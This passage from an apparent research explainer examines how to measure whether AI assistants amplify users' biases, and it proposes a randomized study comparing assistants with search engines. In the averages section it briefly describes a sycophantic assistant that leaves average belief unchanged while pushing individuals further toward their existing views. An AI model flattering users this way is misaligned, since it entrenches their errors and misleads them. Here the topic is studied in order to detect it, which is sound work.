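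Deliberative polls are a fair standard in that comparing against them doesn't require anyone to decide which policy is right. People who disagree about a cash payment may still agree that hearing from opponents and experts is a good way to form an opinion about it.

But a poll also reflects the choices of whoever selects the experts and writes the briefing, and its results can go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed. They also acknowledge that a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll did, and would then score lower because its results differed from the poll's. For factual questions, such as whether heat pumps work in frost, the evidence is a better standard than any group's opinion.

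The more serious weakness for measuring amplification is that the main comparison uses averages, which can hide it. Batista and Griffiths proved that, for their ideal reasoners, a sycophantic assistant can leave the average belief unchanged while individuals become surer. Likewise, if ten supporters of a proposal move from 7 to 9 and ten opponents move from 3 to 1, the average stays at 5 while the standard deviation doubles from 2 to 4.

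A model could therefore match the polls' average shifts and still push people further towards the side they started on. The spread of opinion is the more relevant result here, and the models did worse than the polls on it. But a wider spread isn't always a sign of bias, because people with no opinion may form one after learning about an issue.

The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants found some of them much more enjoyable and convincing than others. This is another reason not to use satisfaction as a substitute for measuring belief.

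### Why the results don't add up

Researchers can't combine all these studies into one estimate, as they ideally would, because the studies measured different things. The newspaper experiment counted topics, the browsing panel counted websites, Anthropic rated conversations, and Hewitt and colleagues recorded opinions. An assistant could lead people to visit more websites and also make their opinions more extreme, and an average of those two effects would be meaningless.

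Cognitive biases were often named inconsistently or left undefined in research before chat assistants. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 127 papers published between 2010 and May 2024 and found 99 terms for 92 biases. In 22 cases, a paper didn't clearly define the bias it mentioned. Confirmation bias was the most common, appearing in 45 papers, partly because the reviewers had used it as a search term.

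The same term can refer to different behaviour. One of the reviewed papers defines confirmation bias as selecting search results that fit one's beliefs, while another defines it as favouring an AI system's output when it matches one's first hypothesis.

Only 18 of the papers proposed ways to detect or measure a bias, and most of those methods suited one bias or one kind of task. Most studies took place in controlled settings, and few examined more than one bias at a time. Boonprakong and colleagues call for shared definitions and more research in everyday conditions.

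Measurement would improve if each study published the queries, the replies, people's beliefs before and after, and the rule for scoring them, as far as privacy allows. Other researchers could then calculate their own measures from the same data. This would be quicker than agreeing on one definition of every bias, which could take years.

### A feasible study

A study of about 1,000 adults who already use an assistant every week could test for amplification directly. Each person would research four questions at home over two weeks. Two would be factual questions with well-supported answers that many people get wrong, and two would be about disputed policies. Participants would use their usual assistant for one question of each kind and a search engine for the other. The researchers would randomize which tool goes with which question, and the order.

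Each participant would use both the AI assistant and the search engine, which comes as close as possible to showing how the same person would have done with the other tool. Participants would keep their own accounts and memory settings, and the researchers would record the model and the date. For searches, they could direct participants to Google's "web" tab, as *The Decision to Verify* did, which leaves out AI summaries.

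The main outcome would be belief in the factual claims. Participants would rate how likely each claim is to be true from 0 to 100 before they start, when they finish and four weeks later. The analysis would focus on those who began on the wrong side. The assistant amplifies their error if, compared with the search engine, it moves them further in the wrong direction or corrects them less. Confirmatory querying would be a secondary outcome, because people write more to an assistant and so reveal more of their opinions. For the policy questions, the researchers could measure whether people moved further towards the side they started on, but they couldn't score anyone as wrong.

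The four-week follow-up matters because an impression left by a fluent answer may fade. Researchers should also use it to ask participants to give the best argument against their view and to say whether they have looked into the question again.

The browser extension in *The Decision to Verify* is a good model for consent. It showed participants the web addresses it had recorded and let them remove any they chose. The new study would also need the text of conversations, which is more private, so its software should record only during the assigned tasks and let participants read everything before they send it. The researchers should count the deletions for each tool, since people might be more likely to delete conversations that embarrass them. The researchers could tell participants at the start that the study compares two ways of finding information, then explain the interest in bias and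 give the correct answers after the follow-up.

Some participants will use the wrong tool. The analysis should still group them by the tool they were randomly assigned, because people who ignore instructions may differ from those who follow them. But if many participants assigned to the search engine use an assistant instead, the two groups' results will look similar even if assistants amplify bias. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence that assistants don't amplify bias, unless most participants had followed the instructions.

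The researchers would also have to state in advance the smallest effect that would matter. Five points on the belief scale is a reasonable choice, though any threshold is partly arbitrary. If about 40% of the participants start out wrong on each factual question and their changes in belief typically vary by 25 points, the study should be large enough to rule out a five-point effect if there is none.

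Suppose after four weeks, people who began with a wrong belief are one point more wrong with the assistant than with the search engine, with a 95% interval from −2 to 4. That would count against amplification, because the whole interval is below five points. An interval from −3 to 9 would also be non-significant, but it would leave the question open because it extends above five points. An interval from −8 to −2 would mean the assistant corrected people better than the search engine did.
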